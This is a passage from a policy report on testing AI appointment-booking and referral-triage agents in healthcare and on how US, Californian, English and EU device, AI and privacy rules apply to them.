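Models change faster than researchers can study them. Hippocratic AI's paper on Polaris 4 is dated 1 April 2026, and the company announced Polaris 5.0 on 30 April (Hippocratic AI, 2026). Its web page *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* already advertises Polaris 6.0. Tan and colleagues ran their study from November 2025 to May 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was out of date when the results appeared in October. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, one of the two best models was discontinued and an upgrade to the other came out before the researchers had finished.

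Waiting for trials also has a downside, because some patients now never get the appointments they were referred for. If an agent could get appointments for even a tenth of the 76,000 Boston referrals that never had one, a two-year delay would affect thousands of people.

Only a comparison with patients who did not have the agent can show whether it gets patients diagnosed or treated sooner. Every earlier stage of testing measures what the agent does. For example, an agent may fill the calendar faster, but with appointments that patients then miss. It may also help confident callers most and leave others further back in the queue.

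Such a comparison need not take long if the outcome is common. A trial that randomises individual referrals needs about 1,100 in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in completed visits from 54% to 60%. The 39 Boston clinics received that many in about half a week, though the researchers would then have to wait some months for the visits. For a rare harm, the trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

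Hospitals can therefore use trials to learn whether agents get more patients seen, and use test calls, case review and monitoring to find rare harms. Trial results can also stay useful longer if hospitals test the workflow instead of the model. In the Google study, both groups had the same model but with different instructions, so its finding that a structured workflow helps may hold for later models.

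After release, a hospital could keep sending a random tenth of suitable referrals to coordinators. It could then compare each new version of the agent with the coordinators' current work, and some staff would stay practised in case the agent fails. If the agent is better, however, one patient in ten would get the slower service, so the hospital should review the results regularly and decide in advance how clear they must be to end the comparison.

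## Which laws and standards apply

Whether anyone can require a hospital to run such tests depends largely on whether the law treats the agent as part of administration or part of care. American and European medical device laws generally treat booking an appointment as administration, but treat judging how soon a patient needs one as care. England's clinical safety standards can apply to both.

### The American exemption for appointment schedules

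The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, excludes software functions intended for "administrative support of a health care facility", including those that handle appointment schedules, admissions and eligibility for health benefits. A developer who answers yes to the administrative question in FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* gets the result "likely not a device". Exempt software does not need FDA's permission, and its maker, unlike a device manufacturer, has no duty to report injuries to FDA.

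FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies* (2019) explains that the exemption covers individual functions, not whole products. For example, laboratory software that stores test results is exempt, but a function that analyses data from a medical device to flag an abnormal value is still a device. An agent that handles the referral for suspected bowel cancer could likewise combine an exempt calendar with a regulated function that decides how soon the woman needs a colonoscopy. FDA could not regulate the calendar, but it could consider how the calendar affects the safety of the regulated function.

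Congress also allowed FDA to bring exempt software back under its control if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA must then publish its evidence with a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must weigh factors including how severe the harm could be and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's output. The second factor would weigh against an agent that books without review. But FDA may never get the evidence it needs, because nobody has to report the agent's errors. The VA's inspector general, not a device regulator, documented the harm from the unknown queue.

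### Where sorting by urgency crosses the line

Software that advises clinicians has a separate exemption with four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and it must let the professional check the reasons for its advice. FDA thinks software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the professional has no time to check.

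The guidance isn't binding, but its examples show roughly where FDA draws the line.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Gives a clinician a list of next steps, such as referral to a specialist | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis |
| Recommends one pathway for chronic low back pain, such as referral to a spine surgeon, for a clinician to review | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
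| Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre | Device |

The FDA gives no general cut-off in days, but it treats a prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours as a device function and is more lenient about longer-term predictions. Suspected bowel cancer falls between these examples. A two-week referral leaves a doctor time to read the letter, so an agent that only recommends an urgency level to that doctor would probably not be regulated as a device. An agent that sets the urgency and books the visit itself replaces the doctor's judgement and loses this exemption. Its developer could still argue that applying the hospital's own triage rules is administrative work, which the guidance does not settle.

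The decision support exemption applies only when the advice goes to health care professionals, which FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. Many schedulers are none of these. If an unlicensed coordinator reviews the output of a tool like Duke's cancer scheduler, the tool does not fit the exemption and would have to qualify as administrative instead.

FDA regulates recommendations to patients even more strictly. Its list of apps that are not medical devices includes those that provide emergency hotline numbers, so a scheduling agent can play a fixed message with the emergency number. But if the agent asks a patient about her bleeding and then advises her to go to an emergency department, that advice is a recommendation to a patient, which FDA's 2026 guidance treats as a device function. FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions,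 but a developer could still reduce its regulatory risk by making the agent worse at recognising emergencies.

### What FDA is considering for agents

FDA asked for comments on AI agents in an August 2026 discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. Comments closed on 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA asks whether agents need extra oversight because they act over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review.

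The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, explains how this would work. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank as high-risk even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Tests of agents would cover human checkpoints before irreversible actions, and sending every caller to an emergency department would count as a harm.

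The FDA's discussion paper will not help a hospital decide whether its booking agent is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves this question open and that formal guidance could take years.

Developers sometimes overestimate how many rules bind them. FDA's system of predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer gets future updates approved in advance, applies only to devices, and the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. Wu and colleagues write that a deployment of ClinGuard is subject to both, but a hospital that used ClinGuard only to arrange nursing facility places might have no legal duty under either.

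### California looks at timing and licences

California has several laws on AI in healthcare, and their scope differs. *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. It exempts appointment scheduling and messages that a licensed provider has reviewed.

A phone call can lose the scheduling exemption partway through. If a patient calls to change her appointment and the agent starts discussing her bleeding, the call probably becomes clinical. The law requires a spoken disclaimer at both the start and the end of an audio communication, but no one can tell at the start whether a call will become clinical. The simplest solution is to disclose the use of AI on every call.

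A second law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of decision support includes AI whose output aids clinical decisions about the "timing of care", according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). This covers an agent that ranks referrals by urgency. Providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise their own judgement when they use such a system. The definition excludes booking, cancelling and rescheduling, as long as a person could do them without a professional licence.

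The law also bans AI from independently doing clinical work that requires a licence, or guiding unlicensed staff through it. Its effect on triage therefore depends on who may lawfully do triage today. If an unlicensed coordinator may choose a patient's clinic under a hospital's rules, an agent probably may too. An earlier draft would have barred providers from basing a clinical decision solely on a decision support system's output, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

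A third law, AB 1609, signed in September 2026, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose customer service chatbots and make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request during business hours. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) notes that the law exempts hospital communications about providing, coordinating or administering care. A patient rescheduling a colonoscopy may therefore have no right under either AB 1609 or AB 3030 to know that the agent is a chatbot.

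In California, developers and users sued over harm caused by an AI agent cannot use the defense that the AI acted autonomously, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The patient still has to find out about the error and prove the rest of her case.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones. Under the guidance, hospitals should have a governance structure, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, monitor performance and train staff. They should also share reports of AI safety events confidentially.

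The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation requirement. The advice on reporting would fill the gap left by the administrative exemption, but only if hospitals follow it.

### England asks what could go wrong

England has two standards for the clinical safety of health IT, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the system. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. It must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

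A hazard log lists what could go wrong, the causes, the harm to patients, its likelihood and severity, and the measures that reduce the risk. For a booking agent, one hazard might be "urgent referral booked into the wrong clinic". The cause could be a misread letter or a faulty triage rule, and one control could be a check against the original referral. The manufacturer can test how often the agent misreads letters, but only the hospital knows whether someone will review doubtful cases on a Saturday.

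This approach suits scheduling well because it starts from possible harm to patients rather than the product's label. It doesn't guarantee a good result, since a safety officer can approve a poor analysis or fail to update it when the model changes. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools calls for compliance with both standards, though it covers documentation, not booking.

Software that judges clinical urgency may be a medical device under UK law as well, in which case the manufacturer must also meet the requirements of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

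### The European Union and emergency triage

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device by the manufacturer's intended purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. EU guidance gives appointment scheduling as an example of hospital software that is not a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. An agent that ranks referrals by the likelihood of cancer would probably need this assessment.

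The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, or because it is on the Act's own list, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for classifying emergency calls. That list could well cover a phone agent designed to decide which callers need emergency care. It is less likely to cover an agent that ranks outpatient referrals, but such an agent could still be high-risk as a medical device.

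These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A hospital should confirm which dates are in force before it relies on the delay. A simpler duty starts on 2 August 2026 and also covers ordinary booking agents. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

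### Who protects the patient's data

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most providers and insurers, along with contractors that handle patients' data for them. Its privacy rule counts coordinating care and referring a patient as treatment. A referral agent can therefore be administrative software under device law and still carry out treatment under privacy law. Clinics can share records more easily as a result, because the usual duty to disclose only the minimum necessary does not apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment.

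HIPAA requires a hospital that buys an agent to have a contract with the vendor that limits how the vendor uses patient data. HIPAA generally does not apply to a consumer agent that a patient chooses for herself. If she gives the agent her referral letter, or asks the hospital to send it her records, HIPAA no longer protects the agent's copy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives her about her data, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about a breach.

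Under California's AB 1979, a business that offers consumers a "health care chatbot" for managing their information or a medical condition will have the same confidentiality duties as a healthcare provider, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. The definition covers only chatbots marketed as supporting health services. A general assistant that books both restaurants and doctor's appointments may fall outside it, even if it holds the same referral letter as a covered chatbot.

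In Europe, protection depends less on who runs the agent, because the General Data Protection Regulation applies to hospitals and technology companies alike. It treats health data as especially sensitive. It also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which could include moving a patient down a waiting list.

### Three agents under these rules

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three agents. The results depend on what each developer says its product is for and what the agent actually does.

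| Rule | Agent that reschedules visits | Agent that ranks referrals by urgency | Patient's own booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Exempt | Probably exempt if it advises a clinician who has time to check, less likely if it acts alone | Not a device if it only books |
| California's AB 1979 | Outside the decision support rules | Decision support | Confidentiality duties if marketed for health services |
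| England's safety standards | Can apply to both supplier and NHS provider | Apply to both | Do not normally reach the agent's developer |
| EU device law | Not a device | Probably a device | Not a device if it only books |
| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI | Probably high-risk | Must disclose that it is AI when it phones a clinic |
| US privacy law | HIPAA | HIPAA | Mainly Federal Trade Commission rules |

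The law matches the actual risk least well for the rescheduling agent. If the agent moves the woman's urgent colonoscopy back by three months, American and EU device law treat the change like moving a yearly skin check, because the legal test depends only on the software's purpose, which is administrative in both cases. The agent has made no formal judgement about urgency, but she waits as long as she would if it had wrongly marked her referral as routine.

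The ranking agent is easier to classify, but its developer can influence how it is classified. The developer could describe the ranking as "capacity management" and have a clinician approve each list. Even a hurried approval may satisfy the wording of a rule about professional judgement. A regulator would have to look at how staff use the product to notice this, and there may be no regulator monitoring exempt software.

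Responsibility is hardest to assign when the patient uses her own agent. HIPAA requires a clinic to verify the identity and authority of anyone who requests a patient's information, but the usual phone check cannot do this when the caller is an agent. Which privacy law applies can also depend on who pays for the agent. If Ferry Health handles a patient's data on behalf of an insurer that pays for its agents, HIPAA probably applies. If the patient bought the agent herself, HIPAA probably does not cover the same call. The patient may be unable to tell which protection she has.
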